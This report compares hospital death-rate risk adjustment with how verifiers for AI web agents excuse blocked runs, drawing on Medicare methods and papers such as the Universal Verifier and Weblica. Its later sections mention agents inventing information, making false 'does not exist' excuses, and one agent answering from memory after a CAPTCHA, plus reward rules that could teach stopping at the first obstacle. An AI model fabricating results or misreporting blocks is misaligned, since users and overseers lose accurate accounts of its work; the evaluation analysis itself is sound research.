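# Hospital risk adjustment as a model for excusing uncontrollable failures in AI agent scoring

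## Two scoring problems and the argument that links them

Risk adjustment is a family of statistical methods for comparing hospitals, surgeons and other care providers whose patients differ. A hospital that treats old and very ill people will usually lose more patients than one that treats the young and fit, even if its staff do equally good work. Agencies therefore compare each hospital's deaths with the number they would expect among patients like its own. AI developers have a similar problem with web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating websites. A web agent can fail because it picked the wrong product or because the shop's website was down, and anyone who wants to know how good the agent is has to tell these failures apart.

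In December 1987 the US Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran the public insurance programme Medicare, published death rates for nearly 6,000 hospitals. At AMI Medical Center of North Hollywood, 18% of the 919 Medicare patients had died within 30 days of admission, while HCFA's calculation predicted between 10% and 17%. The Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Issues Data About Hospitals' Death Rates* (1987), reported that the hospital also exceeded its predicted range for stroke, severe acute heart disease and lung disease. The hospital's vice president for marketing replied that many of the dead had been in their 80s and critically ill on arrival. HCFA's prediction already took age into account but not the severity of a patient's condition, so the hospital's high death rates could reflect either poor care or unusually sick patients.

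An agent's failure can be just as hard to judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of booking the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd. Suppose an agent finds the right flight and enters the right date, but the airline's site then puts up a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, and the user gets no ticket. Whether the agent did badly depends on what else it could have done, such as buying the same seat on another site.

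### Outcome and process

Avedis Donabedian gave medicine its standard vocabulary for this problem in a 1966 paper, reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*. Outcome measures cover what happened to the patient, such as recovery, restored function and survival. Process measures cover what the staff did, such as whether they took an adequate history, justified their diagnosis and operated competently. (Donabedian also listed structure, meaning equipment, staffing and organisation.) He regarded outcomes as the ultimate test, since few people dispute that survival matters. But many things besides care affect whether a patient survives, and a bad outcome does not show which step went wrong. Judgements of process address more directly whether doctors practised medicine properly, but they are less stable and depend on somebody's standards of good practice.

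Agents are scored per run, meaning one attempt by an agent at one task, with its recorded actions and screenshots. A verifier is a program, usually built on a language model, that judges whether a run succeeded. The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft gives each run a yes-or-no outcome label for whether the user's goal was reached, and a process score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent acted in the conditions it met. A run can have a high process score and still fail on outcome when a block stops it. A block is a condition of the site or network, such as a CAPTCHA, a login wall, a refusal or an outage. For example, an agent that finds the right product and then reaches a login wall without a password gets full process credit and a failed outcome label.

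This treatment depends on dividing failures into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A controllable failure is one the agent could have avoided by acting differently, such as choosing the wrong date, inventing a price, or giving up after one attempt. The nearest hospital term for this is preventable death, a death that better care would probably have averted. An uncontrollable failure is one that the agent could not have prevented by any reasonable action.

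The choice between the two measures can change a score substantially. When Rosset and colleagues applied their verifier to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, the agent succeeded on 63.5% of the tasks in one benchmark by process and on 39.9% by outcome. Such a gap can come from blocks or from unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, which usually make the task fail on outcome but reduce the process score only partially.

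A verifier's verdict also has two uses, and a mistake in it harms both. On a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, the share of successful runs becomes the agent's score. In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. A verifier that counts the airline's CAPTCHA as the agent's failure lowers the agent's benchmark score and also trains it away from a series of correct steps. A verifier that excuses failures too readily inflates the score, and in training it may teach the agent to stop at the first obstacle and report it. Published death rates can change conduct in hospitals as well. One modern worry about these rates, listed by the physician Lisa Iezzoni (1996) in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings*, is that providers will avoid high-risk patients for fear of exposure.

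### Case mix and the comparison of hospitals

Case mix is the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, illness and other conditions that affect their outcomes. To adjust for it, an analyst starts from a reference population, usually a large set of patients and hospitals, sorts those patients into groups with similar risks, and finds the death rate in each group. Applying these rates to one hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, the number that would have died at the reference rates. The usual summary figure is the standardised mortality ratio (SMR), which is observed deaths divided by expected deaths (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021, *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*). A hospital with 60 deaths against 50 expected has an SMR of 1.2, and anything above 1 counts as worse than expected.

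People compared hospital deaths long before they had a fair way of doing it. In 1863 the nursing reformer Florence Nightingale's *Notes on Hospitals* printed a table that gave a mortality of 90.84% for 24 London hospitals and 39.41% for 25 county and provincial ones. The statistician William Farr, who supplied the data, had divided a whole year's deaths by the number of patients present on a single day. Iezzoni notes that counting all the patients treated in the year lowers the London rate to about 10%. Critics in the medical press attacked the arithmetic and complained that Farr had ignored severity of illness, since many provincial hospitals refused the dying and patients with tuberculosis or fevers, while city hospitals took everyone. Nightingale had conceded that patients' ages and their state on admission differed between hospitals, but she still thought the difference in death rates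 needed explaining. In the early twentieth century the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman proposed that every hospital follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, ask why. He sorted failures by cause, from lack of skill to "the patient's unconquerable disease", but did not standardise for case mix. In *The End Results of Health Care*, Donabedian (1989) suggests this was because a reviewer who judges every case on clinical grounds does not need statistical standardisation. National comparison by statistics came in the 1980s. HCFA published a first, partial set of results in March 1986, and its December 1987 release covered 5,971 hospitals. GAO, which audits for Congress, reports in *An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988) that the 1987 release gave each hospital's observed death rate beside the range expected for its mix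 of patients.

### The argument in six premises

Rosset and colleagues cite no work on hospitals, so the comparison between the two fields is this report's own. The argument for applying the hospital method to agents concludes that a benchmark can treat blocks as a health agency treats case mix, by estimating the result expected under the conditions an agent met and attributing any difference between the actual and expected results to the agent. The argument needs six premises.

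1. Outcomes mix the rated party's conduct with outside conditions. This is the least disputed of the six. It is why Donabedian wanted comparisons to hold other factors constant, and why Rosset and colleagues keep two scores. One of Farr's critics made the same point by contrasting the "apple-cheeked farm-laborers" of a country hospital with the wizened mechanics of Soho.

2. A grader can record those conditions separately from the conduct. A patient's age is settled before admission, but kidney failure on the third day in hospital may come from the illness or from the treatment. Suter, Li and colleagues (2014), in *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization*, describe how later Medicare measures deal with this. A condition that could be a complication of care enters the adjustment only if it also appears in the patient's insurance claims from the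 twelve months before admission. A run on a website has no such earlier history to consult. The CAPTCHA appears partway through, and the agent's own behaviour may have set it off.

3. There is a reference population from which to learn what to expect under those conditions. For deaths after a heart attack, Suter and colleagues could draw on 511,404 admissions to more than 4,500 hospitals over three years, and the benchmark was how an average hospital performs with similar patients. The equivalent for agents would be a large body of runs, by many agents, on comparable tasks and under comparable blocks. It would also have to stay relevant while both the agents and the websites changed. The Microsoft verifier does without one. It has a language model write a list of criteria from the task alone and then scores the single run against that list.

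4. A condition raises risk by the same amount for every party. In an SMR, as Roessler and colleagues set it out, the expected death rate for a group of patients is the same whichever hospital treats them. If a condition is more dangerous in one hospital than in another for reasons unrelated to care, the calculation misjudges both. Relying on equal effects where they do not exist is called the constant risk fallacy. With agents there is plenty of room for it. One agent may stop at a login wall while another finds the same information elsewhere and finishes the task. Some of that difference is skill, which a score ought to count. Some of it may not be, since a site could admit one company's agent and bar another's.

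5. The rated party cannot write the record of conditions. Victorian hospitals could. Iezzoni quotes an official report of 1863 on hospitals that left out of their death counts anyone who died within 24 hours, on the ground that these patients were already dying when they came in. Nightingale knew of incurable patients whom one hospital discharged and another admitted, only for them to die there within a day or two, which lowered the first hospital's rate at the expense of the second's. An agent's record consists of its actions, its messages and the screenshots. The Microsoft verifier gives the screenshots precedence over what the agent claims, which closes off the crudest kind of false excuse. The agent still decides which pages to open, and so has a hand in what the screenshots contain.

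6. What is left after adjustment reflects conduct. HCFA did not believe this of its own figures and warned readers against treating the gap between observed and expected deaths as a direct measure of quality. It had good reason. GAO found that even in the revised categories of 1988, death rates for the separate diagnoses grouped under severe trauma ran from 4.6% to 100%, so a hospital with the worst of those cases could look worse than it was. The choice of statistical technique mattered too: HCFA's method put 146 hospitals above their predicted range in the 1987 release, and another accepted method would have put about 660 there. Nor did the results hold steady from year to year. The Los Angeles Times, in *Report Points Out Hospital Death Rates*, noted that the vast majority of hospitals with unusually high or low death rates for stroke, severe acute heart disease or lung disease in 1987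 had not had them in 1986. In agent scoring the remainder also contains the verifier's own errors, and it is not always clear what would count as an error. When Rosset and colleagues had two people judge the same runs, the pair disagreed on whether the process had succeeded in more than a quarter of them.

If the premises about the record are false, because agents cause their own blocks or supply the evidence for them, adjustment excuses failures that should count. If a block affects some agents more than others for reasons unrelated to skill, adjustment can rank them wrongly even when the record is perfect. The lack of a reference population would weaken the argument more than either problem. Without one, the grader has no expected outcome to compare with and has to judge each run individually, much as Codman did with the first 337 patients of his small hospital.

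## How hospitals calculate an expected outcome

Codman judged each failure on its own facts. By contrast, a health agency that rates thousands of hospitals calculates how many deaths it would expect at each one. Its analysts choose which outcome to count and over what period, decide which patients to leave out, and estimate how much each illness adds to a patient's risk of death.

### From patient records to expected deaths

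Medicare counts deaths from any cause within 30 days of admission, including deaths after the patient has gone home. Suter and colleagues explain that a death counts against the hospital that first admitted the patient, even if another hospital later took over. A hospital therefore cannot lower its death count by transferring dying patients, a practice Nightingale complained about. Other schemes stop counting at discharge. Under the Dutch measure that Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) studied in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, a patient who dies at home the day after discharge counts as a survivor.

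Before calculating expected outcomes for the heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia measures that Suter and colleagues describe, analysts excluded Medicare patients who were under 65 or had not been in the programme for the full twelve months before admission. They needed that year's insurance claims to see which illnesses a patient already had. If a patient was admitted several times in a year for the same condition, the analysts picked one admission at random.

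Excluding a patient excuses a hospital more completely than adjustment does, because an excluded patient's death does not count at all. Adjustment counts the death but raises the expected number of deaths. Medicare has recently moved one condition, COVID-19, from exclusion towards adjustment. Its stroke measure used to leave out patients who also had COVID-19 on arrival, but *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026), Quality Reporting Center's summary of rule changes for hospitals, lists the end of that exclusion.

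The next task is to estimate each remaining patient's risk. Sorting patients into groups works for one or two conditions, but with a dozen most of the groups would be nearly empty. A logistic model avoids this by giving each condition a single weight, which applies whatever else is wrong with the patient:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this equation, p is the patient's probability of death. Each x records a condition, usually as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and each b is the weight of that condition. The intercept, a, sets the risk of a patient with none of the conditions. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death, where the odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Since the weights add up on a logarithmic scale, each condition multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, the odds ratio. The model uses the same factor for every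 hospital, which is an instance of the constant risk fallacy if the condition's real effect differs between hospitals.

D'Errigo, Tosti and colleagues (2007), in *Use of hierarchical models to evaluate performance of cardiac surgery centres*, fitted a model of this kind to 34,310 patients who had coronary bypass surgery at 64 Italian centres. Of these patients, 895 died within 30 days. Emergency surgery multiplied the odds of death by 3.89, and being on dialysis multiplied them by 3.41. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 1%, emergency surgery raises the risk to about 3.8%, and being on dialysis as well raises it to about 11.8%.

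D'Errigo and colleagues chose the model's variables using a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half, to guard against fitting it to chance patterns. On the whole group, the model scored 0.80 on a common test of discrimination, which means that, given a patient who died and one who survived, it assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time. It cannot predict which patients will die, but it only needs to get each hospital's total about right, which it can do as long as the factors it leaves out are spread evenly across hospitals.

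Adding up the risks of a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths. Ten patients with a 10% risk each contribute one expected death. Written out for groups of similar patients, the SMR, or observed over expected deaths, is

SMR = Σ nₛpₛ / Σ nₛeₛ

where nₛ is the number of patients the hospital treated in group s, pₛ is the hospital's own death rate in that group, and eₛ is the expected rate.

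### An example with two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients. In the reference population, 10% of high-risk patients and 2% of low-risk patients die. Hospital A takes mostly high-risk patients and Hospital B mostly low-risk ones.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 800, of whom 72 die (9%) | 200, of whom 24 die (12%) |
| Low-risk patients | 200, of whom 3 die (1.5%) | 800, of whom 20 die (2.5%) |
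| Crude death rate | 75 of 1,000 (7.5%) | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) |
| Expected deaths | 80 + 4 = 84 | 20 + 16 = 36 |
| SMR | 75 / 84 = 0.89 | 44 / 36 = 1.22 |

Both kinds of patient are more likely to survive in Hospital A, even though Hospital B has a much lower crude death rate. The standardized mortality ratio (SMR) ranks Hospital A as safer.

This calculation is indirect standardisation, which applies the reference death rates to each hospital's own patients. Direct standardisation applies each hospital's own death rates to a reference set of patients. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 patients, half high-risk and half low-risk, and 60 of them die. Hospital A's rates would give 52.5 deaths in this set, and Hospital B's would give 72.5. Dividing by 60 gives ratios of 0.88 and 1.21, close to the SMRs.

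With direct standardisation, both ratios refer to the same patients, so they are comparable, but hospitals rarely have enough patients to use it. If a hospital treated five patients of some kind and none died, its death rate for that group would be zero, and a hospital that treated no such patients would have no rate. Pouw and colleagues conclude that direct standardisation is practically impossible once the adjustment covers several conditions, which leaves indirect standardisation as the usual method.

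The weakness of indirect standardisation is that two hospitals' standardised mortality ratios (SMRs) refer to different sets of patients. Pouw and colleagues illustrate this with two hospitals that each treat 5,000 patients and provide exactly the same care. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, while the expected rates are 6% and 2%. The first hospital has 1,000 urgent patients, with 190 deaths overall against 140 expected. The second has 4,000 urgent patients, with 160 deaths overall against 260 expected. On a scale where 100 means as many deaths as expected, the first scores 136 and the second 61. Direct standardisation gives both of them 100.

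A hospital's SMR depends on its case mix when the ratio of its death rate to the expected rate differs between kinds of patient. If that ratio is 1.2 for every kind, the SMR is 1.2 whatever the case mix. In the table above, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.25 for Hospital B and 0.9 and 0.75 for Hospital A, so the two methods nearly agree. In the example from Pouw and colleagues, the ratios are 0.5 for urgent patients and 2 for the rest, so the SMR depends heavily on which kind of patient the hospital has more of. Statisticians have long known about this problem. Roessler and colleagues cite a 1934 paper in which Udny Yule called indirect standardisation safe only for comparing single pairs of populations.

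### Five requirements for a fair measure

Roessler and colleagues set out five requirements that a fair measure of hospital deaths should meet, and used algebra to check whether the SMR meets them. The answer depends on where the expected rates come from. In external standardisation, analysts take these rates from separate data, such as hospitals in another region. Internal standardisation uses data from the hospitals they are rating, and the expected rate is usually the average death rate in each group.

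| Requirement | Meaning | Met under external standardisation | Met under internal standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | A higher death rate in any group of a hospital's patients always worsens its score | Yes | No |
| Case-mix insensitivity | A different mix of patients, with the same death rate in each group, leaves the score unchanged | No | No |
| Scale insensitivity | More patients, with the same mix and death rates, leave the score unchanged | Yes | No |
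| Equivalence principle | Hospitals with the same death rates in every group, or the same deviations from the expected rates, get the same score | No | No |
| Dominance principle | A hospital that is at least as good in every group, and better in one, ranks higher | No | No |

The failure of the dominance principle is perhaps the most surprising. In one numerical example, two hospitals each have five patients in a first group, with a 10% risk of death at either hospital. In a second group, the first hospital has five patients with a 20% risk, and the second has fifteen with a 15% risk. The second hospital is as good in one group and better in the other, so it should rank higher. The expected rate for the second group is 10%. If the expected rate for the first group is also 10%, the hospitals' SMRs are 1.50 and 1.38, and the better hospital ranks higher. If it is 20%, the SMRs are 1.00 and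 1.10, and the worse hospital ranks higher. The order reverses at 14%. Patients in the first group make up half of the first hospital's total but only a quarter of the second's, so raising the expected rate for that group lowers the first hospital's SMR more.

Internal standardisation adds another problem because a hospital's own deaths count towards its expected death rate. In another of the examples, one hospital treats all 100 patients in a group, plus some patients of a second kind that other hospitals also treat. If 10% of the 100 die, the hospital's SMR is 1.29. If all of them die, its SMR falls to 1.06, because the expected death rate for that group also rises to 100%. That is better than the SMR of 1.14 for a hospital that treats only the second kind of patient.

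Roessler and colleagues recommend external standardisation for this reason, especially where there are few hospitals or where some specialise in patients that others seldom see. An agent benchmark could easily have the same problem. If its designers calculated expected success rates from the handful of agents they were ranking, each agent's own results would strongly affect the rates it was compared against.

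These results use invented examples to show that the SMR can be misleading. How often it is misleading in practice depends on how much real hospitals differ in their mix of patients and in their death rates for each kind of patient.

### What happened with Dutch hospitals

Pouw and colleagues studied the Dutch measure, which covers 50 groups of diagnoses that account for 80% of deaths in hospital. Each group has its own logistic model, with inputs such as age, sex, urgency of admission, other illnesses and social deprivation. The analysts fitted the models to just over four million admissions from 2003 to 2009. In 2009 the scores of 61 hospitals ran from 68 to 132. Fifteen hospitals did significantly better than expected and seven significantly worse.

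Pouw and colleagues first tested whether an urgent admission changed the risk of death by different amounts in different hospitals, which would make SMRs misleading. They found significant evidence of this in 19 of the 50 models, where chance alone would produce two or three. In seven models, they found significant evidence that the effect of the burden of other illnesses varied between hospitals.

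The study then recalculated each hospital's score with a hypothetical case mix, keeping its observed and expected death rates for each kind of patient fixed. If the measure were insensitive to case mix, the scores would not change. When every hospital was given the average Dutch share of urgent patients, scores changed by only 0.72 points on average, and no hospital changed category between better than expected, as expected and worse than expected. Giving every hospital the average Dutch mix of patients' other illnesses made more difference. Eight hospitals changed category, and one went from a score of 95 to 123 and from 23rd place to 57th.

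The largest effects came from giving a hospital the patients of one particular other hospital. Of the 61 hospitals, 35 would have moved into a different category if given at least one other hospital's mix of illnesses, although 13 of those 35 were already close to a boundary.

The Dutch results suggest that indirect standardisation works reasonably well among hospitals with similar patients but can fail badly for a hospital whose patients are unusual. The problem may be worse than these results show, since Pouw and colleagues changed one condition at a time and looked at only two of the nine conditions in the models. They suggest comparing hospitals within clusters, such as small regional hospitals or large teaching hospitals.

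### The Medicare method

Medicare uses a variant of the SMR that gives each hospital its own intercept. Liang, Jiang and Zhang (2023), in *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates*, describe the usual form of the model. Leaving out some notation, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = h + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where h differs from hospital to hospital and the weights b do not. A hospital with a high h has more deaths than its patients' conditions would explain. Statisticians call the model hierarchical because it treats patients as members of hospitals, and hospitals as members of a larger population whose intercepts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

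Quality Reporting Center's *Reviewing Your Fiscal Year 2026 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for hospital staff, shows how a hospital can reproduce its own result in a spreadsheet. For each patient, staff multiply the conditions by their weights and add up the products. They add the hospital's own intercept and convert the sum into a probability of death. The total of these probabilities over all patients is the hospital's predicted deaths. They then repeat the calculation with the intercept of an average hospital, which gives the expected deaths. The published figure, the risk-standardised mortality rate, is

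predicted deaths / expected deaths × national death rate

Suppose the weights for one patient's conditions add up to 0.8, the hospital's intercept is −2.4 and the average intercept is −2.6. The patient's predicted risk is 16.8%, using the hospital's intercept, and the expected risk is 14.2%, using the average one. If predicted deaths for all patients total 33, expected deaths total 30 and the national death rate is 12%, the hospital's published rate is 33/30 × 12%, or 13.2%.

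The hospital's observed deaths affect the result of this formula only through the estimate of the hospital's intercept, which also depends on the intercepts of other hospitals. A hospital's own record almost entirely determines the estimate if it has thousands of patients, but a hospital with very few provides little data, so the model places its intercept close to the national average. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

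The hierarchical model is useful because a small hospital's standardized mortality ratio (SMR) can be extreme by chance. Among the hospitals that Suter and colleagues studied, the median number of heart attack admissions over three years was 40, and a quarter of the hospitals had ten or fewer. About 15% of heart attack patients died within 30 days. A hospital with ten such patients and average care would have 1.5 expected deaths. It would have about a 20% chance of seeing no deaths, which makes its SMR zero, and about an 18% chance of seeing three or more, which makes its SMR at least 2. A ranking by plain SMRs would therefore have small hospitals at both ends, mostly by chance. D'Errigo and colleagues defend the hierarchical model because a small hospital's true death rate is usually less extreme than its observed rate.

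The drawback is that a small hospital with poor care looks much like a small hospital with average care. Medicare further guards against false alarms by calling a hospital better or worse than the national rate only if the 95% interval around the hospital's own rate excludes the national one. By Suter and colleagues' counts for heart attacks between 2009 and 2012, 77 of 2,587 hospitals were better, 19 were worse, and the other 2,491 were neither. These counts exclude hospitals with fewer than 25 cases. Many of the 2,491 may well have been average, but many others probably had too little data to tell.

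Critics also object to using the national average as the value towards which the model pulls small hospitals' estimates. If hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates, perhaps because their staff get less practice, the national average is too favourable an estimate for a small hospital with little other data. The standard model does not account for the number of patients a hospital treats. Liang and colleagues report two modified versions, one by Silber and colleagues and one by George and colleagues, in which the typical intercept depends on features of the hospital such as its number of patients or beds. These versions pull a small hospital's estimate towards the average for small hospitals.

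Analysts can reasonably use hospital size to calculate predicted deaths, because size helps them estimate how well a particular hospital performs. If they also used it to calculate expected deaths, they would excuse a small hospital for its lack of practice.

Liang and colleagues raise a second objection. Hospital intercepts may not follow a bell curve, and a wrong assumption about their distribution can bias the results. They propose a more flexible curve whose shape is estimated from the data.

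It is harder to say how much the choice of model matters in practice. D'Errigo and colleagues applied an ordinary and a hierarchical model to the Italian heart surgery centres. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99, but the lists of unusual centres differed. The ordinary model found eight centres with significantly low death rates and seven with significantly high ones, while the hierarchical model found three and eleven. So a hierarchical model does not always protect poor performers, and here it flagged four centres that the ordinary model had passed. The comparison offers little evidence about very small hospitals, since the study left out centres with fewer than 100 bypass operations a year.

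Medicare uses what Roessler and colleagues call internal standardisation, which means it calculates expected rates from the same hospitals it rates. Because the data include thousands of hospitals, few can change the rates they are compared with by much. Roessler and colleagues show that internal standardisation behaves much like external standardisation when a hospital accounts for a negligible share of each group of patients.

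### Medicare's rules in 2026

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the successor to HCFA, publishes the results online. According to the Quality Reporting Center's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026), the July 2026 release covers 30-day deaths after heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and coronary bypass surgery, as well as a hospital-wide measure. CMS typically updates these measures every July. The stroke measure uses 24 months of data, and the others use 36. Hospitals with fewer than 25 eligible cases get no published rate, but their patients are still included in the calculation.

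The conditions in the model vary by measure. In the payment programme's version, each list begins with the number of years the patient is over 65. The rest are yes-or-no entries for particular conditions, and CMS estimates their weights from all hospitals' data. Most of the measures use insurance claims and enrolment records, so hospitals do not have to submit anything extra.

The stroke model recently switched from Hierarchical Condition Categories, which group related diagnoses, to individual codes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. The new version can give a mild illness and a severe one different weights even if they belong to the same group. GAO's finding about severe trauma in HCFA's 1988 categories shows how much a broad group can obscure such differences.

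The hospital-wide measure also uses clinical data. Claims record that a patient had pneumonia but not how ill the patient was on arrival, which was the North Hollywood hospital's complaint in 1987. Hospitals send vital signs and laboratory results from their electronic records to CMS, which links them with other data, according to the eCQI Resource Center, an online guide to electronic quality measures. From the 2028 payment year, a hospital must supply these data for at least 70% of the relevant discharges. Up to two laboratory results and two vital signs may be missing.

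CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a fact sheet of July 31, announces larger changes to the measures for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, COPD and bypass surgery, starting with the 2028 payment year. The new versions will add patients in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, and use two years of data instead of three. CMS has already made both changes to the stroke measure. It says it is adding the patients because more than half of all beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage, and shortening the period to get a more recent picture of each hospital. Dropping a year would by itself leave hospitals with about a third fewer cases and pull their results closer to the average. The added patients counteract this, and CMS expects the measures to become more reliable on balance.

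The results also affect what hospitals earn. Under its Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme, CMS withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to performance. It converts each death rate into a survival rate and compares it with the median hospital's rate and the average rate among the best tenth of hospitals, both from an earlier period. The programme will not use the new versions of the five measures until the 2032 payment year. Until then, a hospital can have two official death rates for heart attack, one for public reporting and one for payment, calculated from different patients over periods of different length.

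## How agent verifiers excuse failures

Medicare estimates a hospital's expected results from the records of thousands of other hospitals. A program that grades a web agent usually has only the task and the record of one run, so its designers decide beforehand which obstacles should not count against an agent, and a language model applies their rules. Rosset and colleagues published a detailed set of such rules in April 2026 with their Universal Verifier.

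### The Universal Verifier step by step

The verifier starts with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model writes after seeing only the task, each worth a set number of points. In earlier versions, the model wrote the rubric and the scores in a single request, and it tended to write criteria that fit whatever the agent had done.

Even a rubric written in advance can be unfair. In one task, a user asked for a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested, and the run earned 5 of 9 points. Without those requirements, it earned 5 of 6. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes-or-no verdict, so removing the extra requirements changed the run from a failure (0.56) to a success (0.83).

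The rubric should also penalize each mistake only once. In one run, the agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands, then look up his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

Some criteria make sense only in certain circumstances. Another task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or for a report that no such flight was available. The rubric gave 2 points for running the search, 7 for finding out whether direct flights existed and 4 for the seat price. The last criterion is conditional, which means that it counts only if the screenshots show a suitable flight. The process score is

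process score = Σ eᵢ / Σ mᵢ

where eᵢ is the number of points the agent earned on criterion i, mᵢ is the maximum for that criterion, and both sums cover only the criteria that apply. In the actual run there were flights, and the agent earned full points for the first two criteria but only 1 of the 4 for the price. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no flights, the same work on the first two criteria would have scored 9/9. Dropping a criterion resembles excluding a patient from a hospital measure, since it disappears from the numerator and the denominator alike.

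The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines only the few most relevant to each, because a language model given a long run all at once can miss a detail that appeared in one screenshot. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 requests to language models. The verifier scores the rubric once from the agent's recorded actions and text and again with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores may show that the agent invented a claim.

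An agent that excuses its failure often claims that something does not exist, and the verifier has rules for such claims too. If the agent reports that a business has no booking system but a screenshot shows a booking calendar, the verifier rejects the claim. If none of the pages shows a way to book, the verifier accepts the claim unless the missing thing is commonly known to exist. Applying that exception requires the language model's general knowledge of websites, so the verifier does use a kind of expectation from other cases, but nobody has estimated it from data.

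A separate check looks for unrequested side effects. The verifier then sets the outcome label according to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that users will forgive a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 and will usually accept a table booked through OpenTable when they mentioned Resy. They also assume that users will not forgive a warranty they did not ask for. To reduce random variation, the verifier can repeat the final scoring several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome label.

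### What counts as uncontrollable

The rubric tells the scoring model how to treat obstacles, following two lists.

| Uncontrollable (no loss of process points) | Controllable (loss of process points) |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs, login walls without a password, and other faults of the platform | Choosing the wrong product, place, person or service |
| A discontinued product, a closed business or a service nobody offers | Faulty reasoning |
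| Items out of stock, sold out or fully booked | Claiming success without evidence, or inventing information |
| No search result that meets all the user's conditions | Giving up after a single failed attempt |
| | Ignoring available filters or skipping required steps |

Only the first entry on the left covers blocks. The others are facts about the world, which the agent may have established correctly. For these, the outcome label can depend on how the user phrased the task. The AirAsia user asked to be told if there were no flights, so an agent that correctly reported this would have completed the task. If a user makes no such request and the item is out of stock, an agent that reports the problem gets full process credit but a failed outcome label.

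Giving full credit for a blocked criterion and dropping it from the score can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for finding the right product and 4 for adding it to the cart. An agent loses 2 of the first 6 points by ignoring a filter, and then a login wall stops it from adding the product to the cart. With full credit for the blocked step, the agent scores 8/10 and just passes, but with that step dropped, it scores 4/6, or 0.67, and fails. Giving full credit assumes that the agent would have done the blocked step perfectly, so a careless agent can pass because it was blocked.

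### When stopping counts as giving up

The two lists conflict when a site fails once. Suppose a user wants a clinic's opening hours, the clinic's website returns a server error, and the agent reports that the site is down and stops. The same screenshots support both excusing the agent, because the error is a platform fault, and penalizing it, because it gave up after one failed attempt.

Rosset and colleagues list scenarios that partly settle such cases. An agent that clearly reports a block and does not attempt an alternative gets full process credit. An agent that gets round the block and delivers a correct result from another source succeeds on both measures. No scenario covers an agent that tries another source and fails there too. Under a literal reading of the rule, this agent cannot get full credit because it attempted an alternative, and any mistake on the second site can lose it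 more points. The designers may only have meant that the verifier should judge what an agent delivers from the other source once it turns there, and they probably did not mean to punish effort. Used as a training reward, however, the literal rule would favour stopping at the first block.

A failure can be excused only if the agent reports it honestly. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an early version of an agent for retrieving information from live websites that answered from memory after meeting a CAPTCHA. The Universal Verifier's rules would count this as a controllable failure because the answer had no basis in the evidence, even though the agent had no control over the CAPTCHA.

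The agent in the clinic case reported truthfully what it saw, so whether to excuse it depends on whether a second attempt would have worked and whether the task could be done another way. Server errors often clear within seconds, whereas retrying won't get an agent without a password past a login wall. An agent looking for the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston can try several sellers, but one looking for the price of an AirAsia seat has to get it from AirAsia. A reasonable rule would excuse an agent that stopped when further attempts had little chance of success. The record of a run that ended early contains no further attempts, so the grader has to estimate that chance from other evidence.

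### Discarding runs and removing tasks

A grader can leave blocked runs out instead of deciding how much credit they deserve. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, trained web agents by reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The judge labels each run correct, incorrect or "website failure", and the training software discards the website failures. These include timeouts, blank pages, server errors, CAPTCHAs, endless loading and page elements that stay unresponsive after several attempts. The judge may use the label only if the agent was on a reasonable path to completing the task. If the agent had already made a fundamental mistake, the judge marks the run incorrect whatever happened afterwards.

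Discarding a run neither rewards nor penalises the agent. The agent therefore learns nothing from the correct steps it took before the block, which a process score would have rewarded, but it also cannot earn a reward by reporting a block.

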